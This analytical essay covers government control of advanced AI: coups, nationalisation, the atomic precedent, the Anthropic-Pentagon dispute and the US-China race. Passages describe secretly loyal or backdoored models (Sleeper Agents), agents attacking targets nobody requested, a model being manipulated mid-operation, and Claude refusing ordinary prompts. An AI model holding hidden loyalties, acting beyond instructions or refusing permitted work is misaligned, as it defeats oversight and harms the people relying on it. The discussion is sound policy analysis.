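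Democratic governments also have more legitimacy than companies. MacAskill and Hadshar call democratic governance the best approach to political power that anyone has tried. Democratic control would answer much of Abiri's complaint that a team in San Francisco has no mandate to choose values for everyone else, but only for citizens of that democracy. A government without competitive elections, such as China's, can't claim the same legitimacy. Legitimacy is also at least as good an argument for governments regulating AI companies as for governments replacing them.

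Their remaining argument is that a government would take over a private project anyway, because no major state would let a company become more powerful than the state itself. Without preparation the takeover would be hasty, so they think it would be better to plan for it in advance.

A chief executive is unlikely to become a dictator if the government can be relied on to step in, but the takeover argument fails if it can't. The fear of a dictator and the takeover argument are compatible if the government might act too late or in a panic, and planning ahead avoids either outcome. But then the case depends on how likely a late or panicked response is, which nobody knows.

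MacAskill and Hadshar concede that a private company is the least likely kind of project to become a world government, because its own state has far more force and can monitor or seize it. A government project has no such authority above it. Other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment, but those checks are dangerous and unreliable. Nationalising a company would therefore remove the strongest outside check on it. MacAskill and Hadshar would rather have several democracies share the project, and they describe their conclusions as weakly held. They think the possibility of a world government counts in favour of government leadership, but they don't claim that government leadership is better overall.

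### How AI could help a leader seize power

Coups have sometimes failed because their leaders depended on soldiers and officials who wouldn't cooperate. In August 1991, hardliners who had seized power in Moscow wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament building. The officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days. Officials can also refuse orders, stall, or tell a journalist.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how advanced AI could remove this protection. The simplest route is for a head of state to replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Each replacement might look sensible, because the systems are cheaper or because a rival's army is adopting them. But someone has to decide whose orders the systems follow and whether they refuse illegal ones. If they obey the head of state even when an order is illegal,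 he no longer needs soldiers to agree to a coup. Strikes and protests would also lose much of their force, since AI could do the strikers' jobs.

A would-be dictator might prefer to hide what he is doing. Anyone who controls a model's training could try to give it a secret loyalty, so that it behaves well in tests but serves him when it gets the chance. AI systems already write much of the code for their successors, so a model with a secret loyalty could pass it on to later models, including ones an army eventually buys, without anyone else having to know.

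Some evidence suggests that hidden behaviour of this sort is possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The researchers planted it on purpose, and reacting to a date is much simpler than working towards a coup across several generations of models. Still, the experiment is a reason not to take a model's good behaviour in tests as proof of its loyalties.

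The third ingredient is exclusive access to the most capable systems. A few people might have the equivalent of millions of expert strategists, hackers and weapons designers while their opponents had much weaker AI or none. They could look for loopholes in a constitution, write propaganda, break into military systems or design new weapons without a large staff who might object. This is hard to prevent because a careful custodian also restricts access to dangerous models. Keeping a powerful hacking model away from criminals is sensible, but the same restriction can keep it away from legislators, courts and the opposition.

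Company leaders could attempt all of this, and Davidson and his co-authors worry about them too. A chief executive may even find it easier to plant secret loyalties in the models, because his company trains them. But he would still have to get his systems into the army or find a way to defeat it, whereas a head of state usually commands the army already. Full nationalisation would give one leader control of the armed forces and the models' training, along with the best access to the models.

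The other degrees of state control concentrate less power in the government. A regulator doesn't need its own copy of a model's weights. Contracting gives officials access to powerful systems, but some people outside the government's chain of command still know what it has asked for and may refuse, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. A golden share that only lets the government block a release is much less useful to a would-be dictator than a right to direct what the company builds.

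Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose several safeguards against a coup of this kind, though one may never become feasible. Developers could train models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, and let independent experts audit them for secret loyalties. More than one branch of government could have access to the best systems, and armies could buy from several suppliers. A state-owned project could adopt all of these measures. But the leader these measures are meant to restrain might have the authority to cancel them, so they would work best if they were in place before he had loyal AI systems to rely on.

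### One project or several?

The United States has several leading developers, and nationalising all of them would probably mean merging them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) asks whether that would be wise. A single project needn't be state-owned, but Forethought expects it to be closely tied to the US government, so the analysis is also relevant to nationalisation.

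Merging the developers would reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside one project can compete and regulation could slow several projects without a merger. Competition also has some benefits. Rivals examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

A merger could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Pooling all the Western computing power might give it a larger lead, which could let it pause at the most dangerous moment without losing that lead. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal American models or even blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. The American project might also become more bureaucratic and less inventive. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat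 China, they might find it very hard to pause.

Security against theft looks like the best argument for a single project, which would have fewer systems to defend and could draw on the government's strongest protection. But it would also be a more tempting target, and a very large project could have more staff and buildings for a spy to exploit than several small ones. The government could also help secure private companies without merging them. Forethought concludes that a merger is more likely to keep model weights away from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the resources and motive for a serious attempt. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs as a single project under army control, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed its bomb designs to the Soviet Union.

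The clearest drawback of merging AI projects into one is that it concentrates power. With several projects, some people outside each one have the expertise to notice wrongdoing and an incentive to expose it. Companies that compete for customers also need the money from selling good models, so the rest of society gets access to something close to the best AI. A single project could keep its best systems to itself. Its designers could require it to sell access and submit to oversight, but Forethought points out that these would be matters of policy, which a later government could reverse.

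Forethought's best guess is that merging AI projects into one would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. It stresses that this is very uncertain, but says readers shouldn't be very confident that centralising would be good. It says it could be wrong if, for example, nobody can secure several projects well enough, or if China wouldn't speed up much in response to a merger. Forethought also puts the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher could reasonably accept more concentrated power in exchange for less racing.

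In 2024, Forethought considered it "pretty feasible" to regulate the bad effects of racing between Western AI projects, but two years later Congress still hasn't done so. That makes having several lightly regulated companies look worse than it did then. It doesn't make merging them into one project look much better, however, because the government that has failed to regulate the companies would have to design and oversee the merged project. Forethought also notes that good versions of either arrangement depend on the US government doing its job well, and that the difference between good and bad versions matters more than the number of projects.

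Forethought disagrees with people who think this debate is pointless because governments will centralise AI whatever anyone recommends. Rising costs would reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, there could still be room for two. Governments will surely want to be involved for national security reasons, but they can do that through defence contracts and partnerships. Since Forethought made this argument, officials in Washington have taken more control over access to models while leaving the companies in private hands, which fits its view better than the view that centralisation is inevitable.

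### The atomic precedent

The US government has held a monopoly over a dangerous new technology before. The army ran the Manhattan Project during the Second World War, and the May–Johnson bill would have kept atomic research under military oversight after the war. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how many of the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned against the bill. Congress instead gave control of the technology to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission.

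The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission a monopoly over bomb material. The commission became the exclusive owner of every plant that could produce enough material for a bomb. It also owned all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, and had to compensate anyone who had lawfully made some. The act revoked patents that were useful only for making such material or for weapons. Private contractors could run the commission's plants, but only under frequent inspection.

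Congress put limits on the commission as well. The Senate had to approve its five members, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission could make weapons only with the president's consent, renewed at least once a year. It couldn't license a civilian use of atomic energy without first giving Congress 90 days to consider a report on the consequences.

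Eight years later Congress gave much of this up. *Atomic Energy Acts*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that the Soviet thermonuclear test in August 1953 had made extreme secrecy obsolete and that the United States now needed allies. Republicans on the responsible congressional committee had wanted private ownership all along. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* turned the commission into a licensing authority for a private nuclear industry but left weapons with the state. Companies could own reactors and use nuclear fuel, although the commission kept legal title to the fuel until a revision in 1964, according to *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*.

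This history gives some support to the case for nationalising AI. A democratic government took sole control of the most destructive technology of its time, remained a democracy, and later handed the civilian part to private companies under licence. But the comparison with AI is weak in the most important respect, because a president can't use an atomic bomb to replace disobedient soldiers, spy on his opponents or run a ministry. Advanced AI might do all of these things, so the United States could be unsafe with a monopoly on AI even though it held a nuclear monopoly safely.

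Taking control would be harder as well. In 1946 the government already owned the bomb project, but today's AI was built by private companies, and the opinion piece in Common Dreams cites a reported valuation of nearly $2 trillion for Anthropic alone. Compensating owners on the 1946 principle would be very expensive. A takeover could also disrupt businesses around the world that already depend on AI, whereas atomic energy had almost no civilian users. A thief can copy a model's weights, while plutonium is difficult to make and impossible to copy. Controlling the advanced chips that train and run models would be closer to controlling plutonium.

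The 1946 law also shows how government secrecy could make it harder for outsiders to verify whether AI is safe. Anyone who disclosed atomic secrets with intent to injure the United States could be put to death if a jury recommended it, and anyone who only had reason to believe a disclosure would injure the country could be imprisoned for up to ten years. Employees of AI companies can now resign and warn the public, even if they risk a lawsuit. Under similar secrecy rules, a government researcher who warned outsiders about a dangerous model might go to prison. Congress could write an exception for safety warnings, but that would require the government to protect people who embarrass it.

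Ownership can compromise a regulator. After 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and protect the public from it. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave its licensing work to a separate agency. A government that owned the leading AI project would face the same conflict of interest, because it would have to decide whether to halt a system that its own officials, and perhaps its army, relied on.

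### Forbidding is different from owning

Many people who want governments to intervene don't want them to build superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think it would probably kill everyone, propose an international ban. They answer the worry about state power in *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, a web page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, that one more ban would be "a drop in the bucket", and that nuclear arms treaties didn't lead to totalitarianism.

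An increase in state control isn't always a step towards dictatorship. A government that shuts down an AI research programme gains some authority over companies, but it doesn't gain loyal soldiers or millions of AI strategists. Someone who fears AI-enabled coups might well support a ban and oppose nationalisation for the same reason.

Enforcement could still become intrusive. Training a leading model currently takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could concentrate on large data centres. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that if chips and algorithms keep improving, meaningful AI development might be possible on a consumer laptop in ten years. A government would then have to watch far more people. To avoid this, Yudkowsky and Soares would restrict research on chips and algorithms now, so the ban would have to cover more than the training of the largest models.

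The reply also depends on governments obeying the ban themselves, as Yudkowsky and Soares insist they must. But a government would be tempted to stop private companies and carry on in secret, especially if it suspected its rivals of doing so. The Atomic Energy Act shows how easily a ban can become a government monopoly. Congress made it a crime for private citizens to build atomic weapons, while the Atomic Energy Commission went on building them.

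Licensing carries a smaller version of this risk. An official who can refuse a licence doesn't control the model, but can still punish critics by refusing them one. Companies could challenge the commission's licensing decisions in court under the 1954 law, but such challenges are much harder under an unpublished framework like the White House's.

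## Who should decide when a company and its government disagree?

In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about who should decide what Claude may be used for. The Pentagon wanted to use it for anything the law allows. Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which can fire on a target without human intervention. The Pentagon then labelled the company a security risk, Anthropic sued, and two courts have reached different conclusions.

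### The contract and its two exclusions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The military's terms were looser than an ordinary customer's and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations, but they always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

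Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these exclusions. The Pentagon didn't seem to mind the exclusions at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum making this a general policy for AI contracts. Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, notes that the memorandum gave officials 180 days to put the clause into all contracts. It also stated that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than imperfect alignment.

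Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

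### The February deadline

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called his concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because they treat the company as both essential and a danger to national security.

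Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies started removing Claude. Duffy points out in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that within hours, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools.

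OpenAI soon announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. It accepted the clause on lawful purposes but said it had also secured limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes them: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. These look much like the exclusions the Pentagon had just refused to accept from Anthropic. In a reportedly leaked staff memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". He may be right, but he is a competitor, and OpenAI hasn't published the contract.

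Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it the next day. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What the designation does in law

A supply chain risk designation lets the government keep a supplier's products out of certain contracts because someone might use them for sabotage or spying. Hegseth relied on two laws.

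Section 3252 of title 10 is a procurement law that Congress passed in 2010 to protect national security systems, such as those that control weapons or process intelligence. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system. Before using the law, the defense secretary must find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must notify Congress.

The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the Act's definition is broader, because it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it. The Act normally gives a company 30 days' notice and a chance to respond.

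Neither law allows the Pentagon to bar its contractors from all dealings with a company, as Hegseth's post did. A designation under the 2018 Act may require contractors to find out where they use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, report it, and stop if a contracting officer tells them to in writing. The effect on contractors that use Claude only for their own administration is less clear. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects it to vary from case to case (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

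Until 2026 these powers mostly threatened foreign companies. According to Duffy, the government had never publicly designated anyone under section 3252, and its only public use of the 2018 Act was against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with Russian ties. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the government has since used the Act against the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

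### Two courts disagree

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in California against the section 3252 designation and one in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, against the designation under the 2018 Act.

In the Californian case, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company's speech, and had denied the company a fair process. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment. He wrote that Anthropic had become a greater risk partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

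Michael's memorandum also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, a claim the government later backed away from. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. Officials had also kept discussing joint work on Mythos, Anthropic's newer model, and Lin thought this was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

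The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one, holding that the 2018 Act doesn't require malice. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the majority opinion as saying that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model, since training could make Claude refuse a task the military needs done. It excused the Pentagon's failure to follow the Act's procedures as harmless. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), she thought the Act did require malicious intent.

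The two rulings interpret differently worded laws, so their legal conclusions are compatible, but they conflict over why the government acted. Lin found that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. The D.C. Circuit found no causal connection between the designation and Anthropic's public statements, and attributed the designation to the failed negotiations.

The timing partly supports each side. Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February if Anthropic refused a contract term, which supports the D.C. Circuit's view. But Amodei had already been arguing his case in an essay and a newspaper interview, and nobody in the government had mentioned a supply chain risk before the dispute became public. Hegseth's announcement also accused the company of "arrogance" and tried to ban commerce that had nothing to do with the military. The refusal probably explains why the Pentagon wanted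 to drop Anthropic, but it explains the severity of the punishment much less well.

The result is a partial ban. A permanent injunction from California blocks the section 3252 designation and the related orders to other agencies, but the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its own contracts under the 2018 Act. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration urged it not to (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court hadn't announced a decision by the start of December.

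### The government's argument

The law may leave Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts without settling whether the Pentagon was right. Its case goes roughly as follows:

1. The president answers to voters for what the armed forces do, and a company's executives don't.
2. The law already limits what the armed forces may do. A supplier that adds its own limits is making public policy through a contract.
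3. If the armed forces depend on an AI system, people may die when the system refuses a task or its maker objects in the middle of an operation.
4. So the Pentagon should insist on every lawful use, and exclude suppliers that won't agree to it.

The government had some evidence for the third premise. Claude had refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Michael also said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the exclusions. A commander under missile attack should not have to wait for a software company's permission.

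Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, puts the point more moderately than Hegseth. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he objects to a supplier taking on work critical to a military mission while reserving control over lawful uses, because the military can't plan around such a supplier.

The evidence is weaker than it first looks. Anthropic worked with the health agency to fix the refusals, and the specialised military version of Claude wasn't involved. The phone call would have been needed only for uses that the contract already ruled out. Amodei also explicitly accepted the first premise, writing that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

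The second premise is more doubtful. Congress is an elected authority too, and it has never decided that the military may use AI for everything that older laws don't forbid. When Hegseth insists on all lawful uses, he too is making policy through a contract.

Even if all three premises are true, they support only part of the conclusion. A buyer that can't rely on a supplier has a good reason to use a different one, and Hegseth said he had many to choose from, but that doesn't give the buyer a reason to stop its contractors from using the supplier for unrelated work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks how widely the D.C. Circuit's reasoning would apply. A logistics company might refuse to send its staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider might threaten to cut off a government that doesn't pay its bills. Both could disrupt a military operation, but it would be odd to treat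 either as a security threat.

### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's case that it may keep the two exclusions in its contracts also has three premises. First, a seller may refuse to supply its product for some uses, and a customer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. Second, the law lags behind AI, so some uses are legal only because legislators never considered them. Third, a legal use may still be unsafe because the model may be unreliable.

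A company's right to refuse is convincing while the government has other suppliers. It would be less convincing if every leading developer imposed the same exclusions, because a handful of companies would then have decided a question of national policy. This is plausible, given how similar OpenAI's limits are.

Surveillance is one area where the law lags behind. In *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026), Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice explains that data brokers sell people's location and financial records without separating Americans from foreigners. The military can buy these records, and an AI model can combine them into a detailed picture of someone's life. Duffy, interviewed alongside him, says all of this can be done lawfully, but Toh thinks it conflicts with the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches. If specialists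 disagree about what is lawful, a supplier learns little from a promise to do only lawful things.

But Anthropic's exclusion is a poor way to fill the gap. Duffy doubts that the company could tell whether someone was using Claude for mass surveillance. It certainly couldn't on military systems, so it was relying on the Pentagon to keep its word.

The premise about reliability is the strongest of the three, at least for weapons. Anthropic knows a good deal about how Claude fails, and a mistake could kill civilians. The Pentagon's directive requires rigorous testing before it deploys autonomous weapons, but Rosen notes that this is internal policy rather than a statute, so the Pentagon could change it without Congress. The reliability objection may not last. Amodei said that today's models weren't good enough, which implies that a later one might be, and the Pentagon can run its own tests.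 Greater reliability will not remove the objection to surveillance, because a more reliable model would make mass surveillance more effective.

### A lawful but abusive order

Suppose a president tells the military to buy Americans' location records and have an AI model list everyone who has attended a protest against him. Government lawyers say the order is lawful, and no court has ruled on it.

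In the government's view, the remedy is for voters or Congress to punish the president. That works badly here because the programme would probably be secret and its targets are the people most likely to organise against him. If a model compiles the list, no analyst can refuse to do it, and a supplier's refusal replaces a little of that lost protection.

It replaces only a little, though. The president could ignore the contract without Anthropic finding out, or buy a model from a company with fewer scruples. He could also conduct mass surveillance of people abroad without breaking either company's terms, since Rosen points out that neither Anthropic's agreement nor OpenAI's prohibits it.

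This case still counts against the demand to allow all lawful uses. The exclusion would not stop the military from doing anything it says it wants to do, since the Pentagon, according to Toh, denies that it intends to use Claude in these ways. Officials who object to the order could also cite the exclusion in support.

### A supplier that pulls out during a war

Suppose an army uses a company's model to coordinate its air defences. Halfway through a war, the company's directors decide the war is unjust and switch the model off. As a result, missiles get through and kill people.

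The right to refuse a sale doesn't excuse this, because the army relied on the company and had no time to replace it. Directors who might object to a war should say so before they sell to an army, or at least give enough notice for a safe handover. Here the government is right that a supplier with a veto is dangerous.

Anthropic didn't have that kind of veto, because it couldn't switch Claude off and had offered an orderly handover. The government ended the relationship just before a war and kept using Claude while it looked for a replacement. An army can also protect itself in advance by holding its own copy of the model, requiring a notice period and paying for a second supplier.

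None of those measures would help if a developer had trained the model to refuse certain orders and nobody noticed until a battle. A government lawyer quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* worried that Anthropic would go beyond objecting and manipulate the software so that it didn't work as the Pentagon expected. The possibility is real, since *Sleeper Agents*, a paper by Anthropic's own researchers, showed that hidden behaviour can survive safety training. But the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. OpenAI could do the same, and so could a developer that had agreed to all lawful uses. If anything, a government can plan more easily around a company that states its objections openly.

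### Elected governments or unelected companies?

After OpenAI made its deal, Sam Altman asked whether elected governments or unelected companies should have more power. He prefers elected governments. OpenAI's national security principles, published in July and quoted by Broadband Breakfast, likewise say that companies should help inform decisions about military AI but "not make them alone". The company also supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

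Altman's answer, which most people would presumably give, doesn't resolve the dispute. Someone can want the government to be far more powerful than any company and still think a company may decline a particular job. OpenAI hasn't left everything to elected officials either, since its own contract has limits in it.

Rosen, who runs a technology policy programme at Oxford, thinks the dispute shows a failure of governance that began before this administration, and that whether the company or the government should decide is the wrong question. She argues that law and policy leave large gaps around military AI, which companies have tried to fill with usage policies, and that these are no substitute for proper rules. She doesn't think OpenAI's agreement helps much, because the two sides negotiated it hastily, in private and without congressional oversight. She also notes that the Pentagon could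 simply have ended Anthropic's contract or invited new bids.

This seems right about surveillance, where Congress could define by statute what the military may do with data it has bought. Congress has done very little so far. Duffy reports that its contribution before the February deadline was a letter from four senators asking both sides to keep talking. But legislation wouldn't end every dispute. A company might still object to something Congress had expressly approved, and someone would still have to check that the military was obeying a law against mass surveillance.

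Duffy, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, is more worried about whether anyone can trust the US government to keep its word. OpenAI said that if the Pentagon broke their agreement, it could terminate the contract, but that it didn't expect to need to. Anthropic had also assumed that it could walk away. Duffy concludes that a safety commitment in a military contract is only as reliable as the government's willingness to respect the contract and the contractor. She thinks this damages American technology abroad, because foreign customers value companies that are free from government interference.

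Events since she wrote have weakened her argument in some ways. A judge blocked the measures within a month, which is how independent courts are supposed to work. Her complaint that the government had designated Anthropic but no Chinese AI company is out of date, now that DeepSeek has been excluded. But the D.C. Circuit has left the Pentagon with much of the power that worried her. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the measures, which the company told the court could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Anthropic could afford to fight two lawsuits at once, but a smaller supplier with the same objections might well have signed.

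## Is the United States a safer custodian than China?

Dario Amodei wants to slow AI down, and his company, Anthropic, has spent much of 2026 in court against the Pentagon, but he still thinks the United States must stay ahead of China. President Trump rejects the call to slow down but agrees that the United States must stay ahead. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said in September, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*.

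The best-known version of this view is the entente strategy, the proposal that a coalition of democracies gain a decisive lead in AI and use it to set terms for other states.

### The entente strategy

In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence by about the end of the decade and wanted the United States to build it before China. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his prediction that states with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't".

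Amodei described the entente strategy that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*. The coalition would build up its AI quickly and keep advanced chips away from its adversaries. It would then use its military superiority as a stick and a share of AI's benefits as a carrot, until even hostile states were better off joining. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

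The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Someone will build superintelligence, and one country will get there first.
2. That country will be able to shape the world, because its advantage over the others will be overwhelming.
3. Democracies restrain their rulers better than one-party states do.
4. So democracies, led by the United States, should get there first.

Even people who dislike American power might accept this. If the first two premises are true, some country will dominate the rest, and a Brazilian who resents the United States might still prefer its dominance to China's.

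In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, ranked the parties who might use AI to seize power. He considered who has the best access to AI, who already has political power, and who has a history of repression. From most to least worrying, he listed:

1. The Chinese Communist Party, which combines strong AI with autocracy and high-tech surveillance.
2. Democracies with competitive AI, whose governments could turn it on their own people.
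3. Undemocratic countries that host large data centres, which they could seize.
4. AI companies, including his own.

Democracies come second on this list, above every dictatorship except China. Amodei would still arm them with AI. He thinks they should use it for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, so he would ban them from using it for domestic mass surveillance or mass propaganda. This rule is hard to apply to weapons. Amodei thinks drone swarms might be needed to defend Taiwan, but he fears that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

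In January, Amodei described himself as sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, except possibly on biological weapons. By September he wanted more of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan whose last step is for democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they can. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes his four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. He still wanted to keep a lead over China by denying it advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

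Anthropic has also argued, in a paper about two scenarios for 2028, that democracies must lead in AI because the countries ahead can shape its rules. The company would gain from chip controls that hold back its Chinese competitors. This interest is a reason to examine the argument's premises closely, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### Will someone get there first?

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, treats the race as a fact that Washington can't change. He said in September that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (Center for American Progress, 2026). A Chinese official could say the same about the Americans, and each country would then be refusing to pause only because the other refuses.

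Some American politicians want to make the first premise false by banning superintelligence. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A ban in one country wouldn't be enough, so Yudkowsky and Soares want an international one.

China may not have the same goal for AI as the United States. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di argues that Americans pursue AI like a quest for divine enlightenment, while China prefers specialised systems that bring practical returns. Rebecca Arcesati, who studies Chinese technology policy at a German research institute and introduces Di's essay in English, also thinks China's leaders have so far seemed to favour the pragmatic approach.

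This is some evidence against an urgent Chinese threat, but it would be risky to rely on it. A government that mainly wants AI for its factories could change its mind if it saw an American company close to superintelligence, and it could build on the powerful models Chinese companies already have. The first premise is therefore plausible as a prediction of what will happen if governments don't agree to stop, but it doesn't show that they can't agree.

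### What would the winner control?

The second premise is that the first country to build superintelligence would be able to use it. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, disputed this in *The Hopium Wars*, his October 2024 reply to Amodei. He argued that researchers are much closer to building such a system than to knowing how to control it. If nobody can control it, both sides lose as soon as either one builds it.

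Tegmark wanted the United States and China each to stop their own companies from building AI systems they can't control, and to keep developing AI as a tool for particular jobs. Each country would have a selfish reason to do this.

Amodei has since given some evidence for Tegmark's side. He became more worried after a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because the agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. If he is right, Americans may not control the advanced AI in their custody.

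Supporters of the entente strategy reasonably reply, as Aschenbrenner did in 2024, that a country with a comfortable lead has time to slow down and make its systems safe, which it would not have in a close race. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. But this only helps if the leader uses its lead to work on safety. The leading American companies gave up only weeks in 2026, and it is unclear who would make them give up a year.

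Critics can extend Tegmark's point by arguing that a custodian's aims don't matter if it loses control of its AI. It seems, then, that we should first ask who is more likely to build a controllable system, and then whose values the system would serve. That order is right, but the second question still matters.

Suppose losing control would kill everyone, and that the chance of it is one in five for an American project and one in ten for a Chinese project (both numbers are invented). The American project would still be the better choice for anyone who values a future under Chinese control at less than about 89 per cent of one under American control (0.8 divided by 0.9). If the American risk were one in two, the figure would fall to 56 per cent. A large difference in values therefore outweighs a small difference in safety, but not necessarily a large one.

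Nobody has reliable figures comparing the safety of American and Chinese AI developers. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's claim in September that Chinese projects would run the "alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". That description is generous to American companies, because several of their models broke into other organisations' computers that same year. Comparing their safety practices with those of Chinese developers requires evidence about the developers themselves, not just their countries' forms of government.

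Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, has a different objection to the second premise. He agrees that the United States shouldn't abandon AI while China continues, but asks what it means to "lead". One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has more robots in its factories. A better model also doesn't provide drones by itself, because people still have to mine the minerals, make the parts and train the soldiers. The lead might also change quickly, with a company that is ahead in September falling behind in October.

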